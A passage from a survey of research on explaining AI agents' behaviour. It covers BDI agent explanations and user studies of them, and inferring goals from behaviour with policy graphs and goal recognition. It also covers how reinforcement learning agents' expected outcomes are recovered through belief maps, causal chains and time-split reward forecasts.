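A contrastive answer can still rest on a false belief. Davies and Esfandiari discuss a household robot that is asked for a beer and orders it online instead of taking one from the fridge. By their analysis, Winikoff's procedure would first give four factors and then reduce them to one, that no beer was available in the fridge. Their own method, Ex-Plan, compares the conditions of the plan the robot followed with those of the plan that would have produced the alternative. For each condition that only the alternative required, it searches the log backwards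 for the last event that made the condition fail. Here it finds the moment when the robot stopped believing that the fridge contained beer. An owner who can see a beer in the fridge then knows that the robot's information was wrong and has no reason to doubt its aim. Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on three scripted scenarios, without human participants.

Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, look for such mistakes through conversation. The user and the agent gradually reveal their own versions of the beliefs, plans and events behind an action, until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. The user does not have to name an alternative, but may have to ask many questions to find a difference.

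### Which reasons people prefer

The early work on explainable BDI agents came from training simulations, where trainees learn more if they understand why virtual characters act as they do. In the approach Sado and colleagues describe, the agent logs its mental states and actions, and an algorithm picks a few beliefs and goals from the log when someone asks for an explanation. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Maaike Harbers and her colleagues asked 20 people which of four types of explanation they found most useful.

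In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked thirty people to rate explanations of 11 actions involved in cooking pancakes. One group of ten read the goal directly above each action in the agent's goal tree, another read the belief that made the action possible, and the third read the next goal or action in the plan. The goal directly above scored slightly better on average, but the best type varied by action, and for some actions the next goal scored better. When participants composed their own explanations from parts of the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal.

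Preferences also vary with age. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, showed 19 children and 19 adults a small humanoid robot that helps children manage type 1 diabetes. In one example, the robot tells a child that a blood glucose level below 4.0 millimoles per litre means a "hypo". The goal explanation is that the robot wants to teach the child to detect and treat a hypo, and the belief explanation is that it thinks the child does not know which measurements indicate one. Adults were significantly more likely than children to prefer the goal explanations. The researchers had predicted this, partly because adults want to know the aims of whoever is teaching them.

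These early studies did not include valuings, which later turned out to be popular. In a first survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour. They preferred explanations that combined beliefs with a valuing, or that compared the options concretely, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Both ranked above beliefs alone and above Harbers' proposed combination of a goal and a belief ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room").

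Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested explanations of the behaviour of a phone assistant called SAM. SAM buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button. Participants ranked five explanations built from beliefs, desires, valuings and links, where a link describes how one step prepares for another. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links cut them by about two thirds. Participants most preferred the explanation that combined valuings and beliefs. The evidence on links is weak because only one explanation contained them, and it was also the longest.

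Besides expressing a preference, SAM's valuing stated that the bus was quicker than walking and added, "I believe that is the most important factor for you". A user who cycles for the exercise would learn from this that the assistant had misunderstood their priorities. The goal, "to allow you to catch the bus", would not have revealed the mistake. The survey measured how people ranked and rated the explanations, but did not test whether they noticed such errors.

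A goal on its own did very badly in a more recent study. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described a kitchen robot to 33 students and academics. In one scenario the user asks it to load the used cups into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated how useful various explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5:

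| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| The key circumstances | 4.38 |

This seems to conflict with the pancake study, in which the goal did slightly better than the other types. The results probably differ because the two studies used goals from different levels of the tree. A user who has just asked the robot to put the cups in the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that this is its goal, just as readers learned nothing from the empty explanations in the Social Security experiment. The user needs to hear the smaller goal of opening the dishwasher door, and that the robot is doing this now because the door is closed and it cannot open it while holding cups.

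The same study found that surprise makes people want explanations. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that people wanted one by 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their robot a list of pairs of actions that a user expects to happen in sequence. When its next action does not form a listed pair with the previous one, the robot explains the action and adds the pair to the list. The explanation gives the conditions attached to the goals above the action, and the steps up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. But the robot then treats the pair as expected, so if it later has a different reason for the same pair, it does not tell the user. The researchers built a prototype but did not test it on users.

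Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people like. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) reports one exception, a long-term trial in which children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used a support system for two and a half to three months. The children alternated between explanations based on beliefs and goals, explanations that also used emotions, and no explanations. They followed the system's suggestions, such as playing a quiz or watching a video about diabetes, more often when it gave no explanation. Kaptein and his colleagues suspected that the explanations told the children things they already knew. The result does not show whether the explanations put the children off or helped them make a reasonable choice to decline.

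### Trust in full and contrastive explanations

Winikoff then tested whether contrastive explanations work better than full ones. He recruited participants online and received 161 responses. He removed 30 people who had failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. The remaining 104 had received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 people in each group.

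Everyone read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. In one, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer. The contrastive one gave only the missing mixer. After each scenario, participants reported whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they answered a longer set of questions about trust, with these median scores out of 5:

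| System | Contrastive explanations | No explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.04 for the drone). Elsewhere the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest for each system either way. Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation, so the result could mean that contrastive explanations raised trust, that full ones lowered it, or a little of both.

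The evidence that full explanations did some harm is firmer. In two scenarios, people who read them were less convinced that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations can reduce confidence, and compares the result with the diabetes trial.

The other measures showed smaller differences or none. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation similarly for quality and level of detail. In two of the six scenarios, contrastive explanations made people more confident than full ones did that the system had acted correctly, and in one scenario they made people feel that they understood the system better. With six tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck alone is roughly one in four. Shown both versions side by side, participants preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and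 the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest.

The wording partly explains this. In one of the two scenarios where people preferred the full version, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was just that it had a spatula. The software had compared this action with tossing the pancake, but readers may have wondered why the robot was flipping it at that moment. In the other, a drone with a low battery heads for a charging station, and the contrastive explanation was that it had not yet reached the station, which leaves out the low battery. Winikoff concludes that users should name the alternative themselves.

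The materials also limit what the experiment shows about purpose. None of the contrastive explanations printed in Winikoff's supplement includes a goal, so participants were in effect comparing a short list of circumstances with a longer list that added goals. They trusted the system more when its explanations left out what it was trying to do. Neither version includes a valuing, so the experiment did not test the element that people had liked most in the earlier surveys and from which they would have learned most about the system's priorities.

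Most importantly, both systems behaved properly in every scenario. Participants had no misaligned agent to detect, so the experiment cannot show whether they trusted the system for good reason or would have trusted any system that gave a short explanation. A drone that took supplies to the nearest responder instead of the one in greatest need could provide an equally short and accurate explanation. Winikoff describes the result only as higher trust in a trustworthy system.

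The experiment did contain one mismatch between a stated goal and an action, apparently by accident. In two scenarios the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation said its task was to guide the first responder. People who read this were not significantly less convinced that the drone had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. They may have overlooked the wrong goal or taken it for a wording mistake, and the questions after each scenario did not cover what they thought the drone was trying to do.

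## Inferring the goals of an opaque agent from what it does

Many agents have no readable list of goals to cite in an explanation. If an agent's policy is a neural network and its developers keep the reward function private, outsiders can only watch what it does and guess which goals would explain it. Guesses based on a few episodes can easily be wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to check them against large records of behaviour.

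### Policy graphs

A policy graph is a map of an agent's recorded behaviour. It has a point for each kind of situation, and links that give the probability of getting from one situation to another by a particular action. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, credits the technique to Hayes and colleagues, whose version explained actions by the situation in which the agent took them. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, added goals. Their method has five steps:

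1. Record the agent's states and actions. This requires no access to its program.
2. Reduce each detailed state to a few plain facts, such as "battery low" or "next to the charger".
3. Count how often the agent took each action in each state, and how often that action led to each next state. These proportions estimate the agent's policy and the way its surroundings respond.
4. Propose desires. A person names an action and the states in which it would fulfil the desire, for example docking when the battery is low and the charger is adjacent.
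5. Compute the agent's intention towards each desire, which is the probability that it will fulfil the desire from its current state.

For a desire d and a state s, the formula is

intention(d, s) = sum over paths of P(path) × P(desired action in the path's last state)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. P(path) is the product of the action and transition probabilities along that path.

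Suppose observers have recorded the delivery robot 100 times with a low battery, one move away from its charger. It moved towards the charger 80 times and reached it 72 times. Someone blocked its way the other eight times. In the graph, the move therefore has a probability of 0.8, and its success has a probability of 0.9. If the robot always docks once it reaches the charger, and no other path leads there, its intention to recharge is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72.

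Few users would want to call a 10% chance an intention, so they set a commitment threshold, and the software ignores any value below it. With a threshold of 0.5 the robot counts as intending to recharge, and with 0.8 it does not. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure "interpretability" as the proportion of time the agent has an intention above the threshold, and "reliability" as the probability that it then fulfils that intention. Lowering the threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations are wrong. Both measures are calculated without asking people anything, so a high interpretability score shows that the graph usually provides an answer, but not whether a user would understand it.

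The researchers tried the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook onion soup and serve it. At one point an agent stands in front of a finished pot, holding a dish. The graph can answer three questions about it:

- What does it intend to do? It intends to serve soup, with a value of 0.505.
- Why does it interact with the pot? Doing so raises that intention by 0.08 on average.
- How will it serve the soup? It will fill the dish, go right, go down and hand the soup over.

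The value is barely above the 0.5 threshold because the agent's partner often fetches a dish as well, and the agent then tends to leave the serving to the partner. The graphs also showed that one pair in a small kitchen specialised completely, with one agent cooking and the other serving. The reward function did not specify this division of labour, since it rewarded both agents only when one of them served soup.

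A graph can misrepresent the agent if its simplified states leave out information the agent relies on. To check for this, Gimenez-Abalos suggests building a copy that picks its actions from the graph's probabilities and comparing its score with the original's. A large gap is a sign that the graph may be inaccurate, but a copy can also score about the same as the agent while behaving differently. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues report that some copies scored higher than the agents they imitated, and conclude that those graphs may have captured a different policy. More detailed states would help, but observers would then see each state less often and estimate its probabilities less accurately. This is a particular problem for the critical situations that most need explaining, because they are often the rarest.

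### Wanting a result and being able to get it

An intention of 0.72 can arise in different ways because, as Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, the number combines how much the agent favours a result with how feasible the result is. Her remedy, still in development, is the potential intention, which is the highest value the intention could reach if the agent chose all its actions to fulfil that desire. The delivery robot's potential intention to recharge is 0.9, since people would still block its way one time in ten. The table compares this robot (robot A) with two others.

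| Robot | Chooses the move | Move succeeds | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Robot B does everything it can to recharge, so its owner should clear the corridor. Robot C could nearly always recharge but rarely tries, so its owner should find out what it is doing instead. Distinguishing between an agent that can't pursue a goal and one that doesn't try would have helped in a second Overcooked kitchen, where an agent showed no intention for long periods. It was waiting for its partner to pass onions over a counter and could not cook without them.

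A gap between the two figures does not show whether Robot C is pursuing a different goal or never learned in training that this move leads to the charger. The potential intention also depends on the recorded transitions, so it would miss a route that the agent has never tried.

For agents that know their environment perfectly, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts behaviour as evidence of an intention only if no available policy would give a higher probability of reaching the goal. Robot B passes this test, but robot A fails it although it heads for its charger four times out of five. The test therefore suits agents that always choose the best action, and would miss many goals of an agent that still acts erratically at times because of its training.

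### Real driving data

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes recorded in cities. They used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and described every moment by eleven facts, such as the car's speed and whether there was a pedestrian ahead. They then proposed a list of safe desires, such as stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and a list of unsafe ones, such as passing a stop sign without braking. With a threshold of 0.5, they obtained these results:

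| Desire | Share of the time attributed | Probability of fulfilment once attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Because the graph includes unsafe desires, an inspector could use it to find unwanted conduct, for example by picking out the moments with a high intention to ignore a stop sign and watching those scenes. The 3.2% is not a rate of traffic violations, because the definition covers any moment in which a moving car near a stop sign neither brakes nor stops, and so may include a car that brakes half a second later. The data also lack the colour of traffic lights. The researchers treated every light as red, so a car that correctly drives through a green light looks as if it had failed to stop.

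Some patterns in the graph may come from the data rather than the car. At night, the car never showed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that its vision may be worse in the dark, that the labels may be wrong, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. In one scene, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre because the map lacked part of a lane divider.

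That scene also produced a poor explanation. Another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. According to the graph, it braked to further a lane change to the left, since braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason was to avoid a collision, but the researchers had not included that in their list of desires. They acknowledge the gap and plan to extend the list. They also plan a user study, since this evaluation did not test whether the explanations help anyone judge the car's conduct.

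### Goal recognition with weight of evidence

Goal recognition ranks a fixed list of possible goals by how well each fits an agent's actions so far. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that may be heading for a supermarket, a gas station or a park. A planning program finds the best route to each place. After every move, it also finds the best route to each that begins with the moves already made. The less those moves lengthen the trip to a place, the more probable that place becomes. The car's first two moves lie on the best route to all three places, so they don't favour any of them. Its right turn makes the park less likely, and when it passes the turn-off for the gas station, the supermarket becomes the most probable goal.

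Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, explain such rankings by pointing to the most telling action. For a predicted goal g and an alternative g′ that were equally likely at the start, they calculate after each action

weight of evidence = log [P(g given the actions so far) / P(g′ given the actions so far)]

If the probability of g is 40% and that of g′ is 20% given the actions so far, the weight is log 2, or about 0.69. To answer "why g?", the software selects the action with the highest weight. To answer "why not g′?", it selects the action with the lowest weight and adds a counterfactual action, which is what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing g′. For example, the agent moved right but would have moved up if it had been pursuing g′.

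In a first test, 65 people watched clips of a puzzle game and predicted which goal the player was pursuing. Those who read explanations predicted better than those who saw only the system's output (p = 0.03). In the main study, 280 participants judged eight situations at sea, estimating which of three ports a vessel was heading for and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it on suspicion of illegal activity. One group had no AI help, another saw the system's predictions, a third also saw the strongest evidence for them, and a fourth saw counterfactual actions as well.

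People who saw predictions without explanations were worse at identifying the port than people who had no help (p = 0.002). The fourth group did better than people who saw only predictions (p < 0.001), but its advantage over people without help was not significant (p = 0.1). So the explanations mostly offset the harm caused by the predictions. Evidence without counterfactual actions made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, and adding the counterfactual actions reduced this effect. Both kinds of explanation also made people slower.

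The groups did not differ in accuracy on the Coast Guard decision (p = 0.98), but the fourth group trusted the system more than people who saw only its predictions, on all four of the study's trust ratings. The Coast Guard decision is closer to an alignment judgement than naming a port is, because participants had to decide whether the vessel's conduct was acceptable. The comparison is still loose, because they were judging a vessel by legal rules rather than an AI agent by their own goals.

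In the 2025 paper, Alshehri and colleagues stopped recommending a goal and instead showed users evidence for and against each one. The formula now compares a goal with all its rivals together, and takes account of its starting probability:

weight of evidence = log [P(g given the actions so far) / (1 − P(g given the actions so far)) × (1 − P(g)) / P(g)]

A positive weight supports the goal, a negative one counts against it, and zero does neither. The car's destinations receive these weights:

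| After | Supermarket | Gas station | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.56 |
| Move 6 | 0.64 | −0.11 | −0.76 |

With three equally likely destinations at the start, a weight of 0.64 corresponds to a probability of about 49%. The supermarket is the best guess, but the car is about as likely to be going elsewhere. Each weight also reflects everything seen so far, not just the latest move. The software cites move 6 as the best evidence for the supermarket because the weight is highest there, although the largest increase, from 0.26 to 0.51, came with move 5.

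A study of 275 people compared this approach with two versions of the earlier system, one that showed probabilities and one that named only the predicted goal. The system's predictions were wrong half the time. In three of the four complex situations, people who saw evidence for and against each goal identified the port more accurately than people who saw only the predicted goal. They did worse in the other complex situation and in the two simple ones. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than either other group, but also fewer correct ones. Results for the Coast Guard decision were mixed. People found explanations of a single predicted goal more satisfying and more detailed, even though wrong predictions from that system misled them more easily.

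### Where the inference fails

All these methods depend on people to list the possible goals. Alshehri and colleagues use a definition of goal recognition that assumes the true goal is on the list. If the car were driving to a school, the system would still divide 100% among the supermarket, the gas station and the park. A policy graph can leave behaviour unexplained, which at least gives users a warning. In the driving data, the listed desires left behaviour unexplained about a quarter of the time, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend searching such stretches for new desires to test. But the braking example shows that a graph can also assign the wrong purpose to an action when the right one isn't listed. A user checking for harmful aims therefore has to think of them in advance, as the researchers did with the ignored stop signs.

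Most methods also assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time. Montese describes a car with two goals, changing lanes and staying safe. It can pursue both while the road is clear, but when another vehicle cuts in, it brakes, putting safety first. A policy graph gives each desire a separate number but does not show which one the agent would give up, so it cannot supply the valuings that a BDI agent can report. Montese plans to infer these priorities from the agent's choices and to map which goals help or hinder one another.

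A harder problem is that one behaviour can fit many goals. The delivery robot took the paved street, which guaranteed both a smooth ride and a missed deadline. If someone proposed "arrive late" as a desire, the graph would give it an intention close to 1 and an equally high potential intention. The strict test in *Towards Responsible AI* would not exclude it either, because no other route made lateness more probable. These measures predict what the agent will bring about, but they cannot distinguish its purpose from a side effect that always accompanies it.

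More recordings of the same kind do not solve this. In the video game where the coin always lay at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would receive nearly the same intention values, however many runs observers recorded. The two goals lead to different actions only in situations that the recordings lack. For the same reason, a policy graph cannot explain why an agent did not take an action that it never took in the recordings. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using a program to explore the missing situations if researchers have access to the environment. In the coin game, researchers could move the coin and see where the agent goes.

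## Recovering the outcomes a learning agent expects

Developers can record what a learning agent comes to expect during training, which gives them evidence that outside observers lack. Yau and colleagues use such records to explain an action by the future states that contributed to its Q-value. Other researchers express forecasts in more familiar terms, such as the probability of success or the expected time of each event.

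### Why a Q-value hides the expected future

A Q-value is a total, and quite different futures can add up to the same total. Yau and colleagues show this with an agent that moves up or down twice and receives a reward only at the end, with no discounting:

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The agent can earn 2 points by going up twice or down twice, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take. In a longer chain of such choices, many routes could have the same value.

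Yau and colleagues generalise the example by proving that, if a task has more than one optimal policy, no method is guaranteed to recover an agent's expected future from its Q-values after training. This rules out the shortcut of training a second program to guess an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

The paper concludes that no after-the-fact method can produce this kind of explanation, but its proof only covers recovering expected outcomes from values alone. Someone who also knows where each move leads can work out that an agent that has gone up will go up again, because that move then has the higher value. Someone who can run the agent can watch what it does, but its current behaviour may differ from what it learned to expect.

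### Belief maps

To keep the missing information, Yau and colleagues add a second record to ordinary Q-learning. For each action in each state, the software stores a belief map. The map gives every combination of state and action a weight for how often the agent expects to reach it, with later visits discounted. After each move, the software updates the map H for the action just taken:

new H = old H + α × (mark + γ × H of the best action in the next state − old H)

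The map's update is the Q-learning rule with a mark in place of the reward. The mark is 1 for the current state and action and 0 for all others, so the map adds up expected visits in the same way that the Q-value adds up expected rewards.

Take the delivery robot on the paved street, with γ at 0.9 and 10 points for delivery on the third move. Once the robot has learned the route, its map for "take the street" contains three weights:

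| Move | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of street | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second stretch of street | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |

The products add up to 8.1, which is the Q-value of taking the street. The map for the yard has a weight of 1 on the jolting first move and 0.9 on delivery, which gives the yard's Q-value of 7 in the same way. From the Q-values alone, the lawyer would learn only that the street's is higher by 1.1. The maps show that by taking the street, the robot expects to deliver later but avoid a jolt.

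A second theorem guarantees this match between map and value. If every entry in both tables starts at zero, the map multiplied by the rewards equals the Q-value after every update. The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero, and each update changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal. For example, with α at 0.5, the robot's first delivery raises the Q-value of the delivery move from 0 to 5. It also raises that move's weight in its own map from 0 to 0.5, which gives 5 when multiplied by the reward of 10.

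The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. In blackjack it also depends on the dealer's hidden cards, so Yau and colleagues added four end states, such as "hit and bust" and "stuck and won", each with a fixed reward. They proved the same result for two other learning methods, Monte Carlo control and double Q-learning.

The map can match the Q-value exactly and still be an inaccurate forecast. After that first delivery, they match, but both are only half of what they should be. Each weight also combines the probability of a visit with its delay. With γ at 0.9, a weight of 0.81 could mean a visit that is certain to happen two moves later or a 90% chance of a visit on the next move.

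The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because they start from random numbers and the first step of the proof fails. Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to produce the maps for agents that balanced a pole or drove a taxi, and found the results informative. But they warn that a wrong map could lead people to misread an agent's intention. Engineers might then make a harmful correction, or investigators might blame the wrong party for an accident.

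Maps also become very large. For the pole-balancing task, the researchers reduced the situations to 162, with two actions in each. That requires 324 Q-values, but a full set of maps has 324 × 324 entries, about 105,000. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of human concepts instead. A chess program could then explain a move by reporting that it expects to pin a knight later.

### What the agent learned to expect and what it would do now

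The main alternative to a belief map is forward simulation, in which a program starts from the current situation, applies the agent's policy step by step, and records what happens. Yau and colleagues compared the two methods on the badly trained blackjack agent that stopped drawing cards too early. In their example, the dealer shows a 5 and the agent's cards add up to 7. A simulation that deals cards at the true odds shows the agent stopping early, but it can't show that the agent overestimates its risk of going over 21. The belief map shows this overestimate because it contains the outcomes the agent learned to expect from its few training examples.

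An agent's belief map can differ from a simulation even when the agent has learned nothing false. In the pole-balancing task, the physics involve no chance, so a simulation from the same start always gives the same result. But the agent receives only rough categories of position and speed, so it can't tell exactly where it is starting from, and its belief map covers many possible futures.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) make a related distinction between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often did not make clear which of the three it was explaining, so its explanations could be misleading or wrong.

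To judge whether an action aligns with their goals, users mainly need to know what the policy would bring about under present conditions, because that result will affect them. A belief map is more useful for finding out why the result is unwelcome. Suppose roadworks appear on the delivery robot's street after training. A simulation that includes them shows a very late delivery, while the belief map shows that the robot expected a much earlier one. The lawyer can reject the trip based on the simulation, and the engineer can tell from the map that the forecast is out of date. If the map had also shown a late arrival, the engineer would have to check whether the objective gave any weight to the deadline.

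Belief maps also help distinguish an aim from a side effect, a problem that inference from behaviour left open. A map that included the time of day would show that the robot expected to arrive after noon. Since no reward depends on arriving late, lateness would contribute nothing to the Q-value, and the engineer could rule it out as an aim. Belief maps do not help with the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, because the two would have almost the same weight in its map.

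Simulations have a practical drawback too, since their raw output is often a list of coordinates or sensor readings. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) translate this output into terms users know. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. The method needs the agent's policy, a model that predicts the next state, and classifiers. The classifiers turn each state into facts such as "next to a wall", and each action into outcomes such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. Designers label each outcome as good or bad.

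A user can ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The software answers in four steps:

1. It builds a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. It simulates both policies for a set number of moves and keeps the most likely path for each.
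3. It translates both paths into the users' terms.
4. It removes the consequences that the paths share and reports those that only the agent's own path would have.

The most likely path can leave out an unlikely disaster, as Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. They also say that the method needs a fully known model of the environment, which is too strong, because van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that a simulation is separate from the calculation the agent used to choose its action. The agent may therefore have chosen the action for reasons unrelated to the differences the simulation shows.

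### Probabilities, causal chains and named features

The simplest forecast is a single probability of success. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, want robots to replace "the Q-value of going left is −0.181" with "going left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal". They calculate the probability in three ways:

- From memory. The robot stores every action it takes in training. The probability is the number of times it took the action in a successful attempt, divided by the number of times it took the action at all.
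- By learning. The robot keeps a second table, which it updates like the Q-values but without discounting. In place of the reward, it records 1 when it completes the task and 0 otherwise.
- From the Q-value. A formula converts the Q-value directly, which needs no extra memory.

The first method uses more and more memory as training goes on. It also counts early failures from a time when the robot was still trying things at random, so it can understate what the trained robot would achieve. The third method starts from the idea that, if the only reward R comes at the end, a Q-value is roughly R reduced by one discount for each remaining step. The formula, for a task without random disturbances, is

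probability of success ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. Cruz and colleagues chose this shape to fit the results of the other two methods, and found that all three agreed closely in their tests. In the navigation task, each room along the way had an exit that ended the attempt, so longer routes gave the robot more chances to fail.

The formula can mislead when risk does not rise with distance. The delivery robot is certain to deliver by either route, but the formula gives a 95% chance of success for the street (Q = 8.1) and 92% for the yard (Q = 7). The yard scores lower because of the jolt penalty, although the jolt does not make delivery less likely. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives a 54% chance to a certain success 20 steps away, and 0% to one 44 steps away.

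Even an accurate probability of success depends on how the designers define success. "Taking the street gives a 100% chance of delivery" would be true of the robot that arrives ten minutes after the deadline. The lawyer would notice the problem only if success meant delivery by noon.

A causal chain shows in more detail how an action is supposed to help. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and destroy the enemy's forces. Their method needs a hand-drawn graph of which quantities affect which others. During training, the software learns equations for the size of each effect. To explain an action, it follows the graph from the action to the quantities that bring rewards. It then reports the action's immediate effect and the end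 of the chain, leaving out most of the steps between.

In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The software compares the agent's one depot with the three it would need before barracks became the better choice. It answers that more supply depots would serve the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings. This answer combines an expected effect with a purpose. But the purpose comes from the graph, where the designers linked destroyed units and buildings to rewards, and the equations describe how the game responds to actions. Neither the graph nor the equations record how the agent made its choice, so an agent that had learned a different goal could receive the same explanation.

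A later method, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, combines such graphs with decision trees but, as Cruz and colleagues point out, still requires people to know the causal structure in advance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes that requirement by discovering the graph from the agent's training data. In another StarCraft task, the resulting graph had no link between the number of workers and the amount of money. The researchers concluded that the agent had not built extra workers often enough to learn what they were good for.

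Lin and colleagues answer their own objection to simulation by making the forecasts part of the agent's decision. Designers first name features of the future that people can understand, such as fuel use, a safe landing or damage to a base. One network predicts the total of each feature that will follow from an action. A second network takes only these predictions as input and combines them into the Q-value, so any difference between two Q-values must come from differences between the predicted features. The software calculates how much each feature contributed, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference in value.

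Long lists of contributions would overwhelm users, so the software selects the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse. Its prediction about a safe landing was enough by itself to explain the preference.

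Other examples exposed faults. One agent had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart on the track. When the cart was about to run off the left end, the agent still preferred to push it left, and the explanation gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had evidently not learned how dangerous the left end was, although it acted correctly in the mirror-image situation.

In a strategy game with two lanes, another agent had enough money to defend its base in the bottom lane but bought only one building there and lost. The explanation showed that the agent had correctly predicted that more buildings would protect the base. But it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane, probably because its training opponent had never beaten it through the bottom lane. The fault was in how the agent weighed its forecasts, so a user who saw only the forecasts would have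 missed it.

Agents built this way learned about as well as standard ones in all three games, but someone has to choose the features. If the delivery robot's designers included jolts and deliveries but not arrival times, its explanations could not include the deadline.

### When each outcome should happen

A forecast can give the right events and still omit when they will happen, which is often what users care about most. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split into time steps, the same values look very different:

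| Route | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone prefers to go down only because it gets the coins sooner, so an owner who doesn't mind waiting would be just as happy with the chest.

Towers and colleagues changed the agent's network so that it outputs a list of the rewards it expects at each of the next N steps, plus one figure for all later reward. The list adds up to the Q-value, but the Q-value alone is not enough to reconstruct the list. They retrained existing agents that played Atari video games rather than training new ones from scratch. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. The forecasts are those of the retrained agent, which may not behave exactly like the original.

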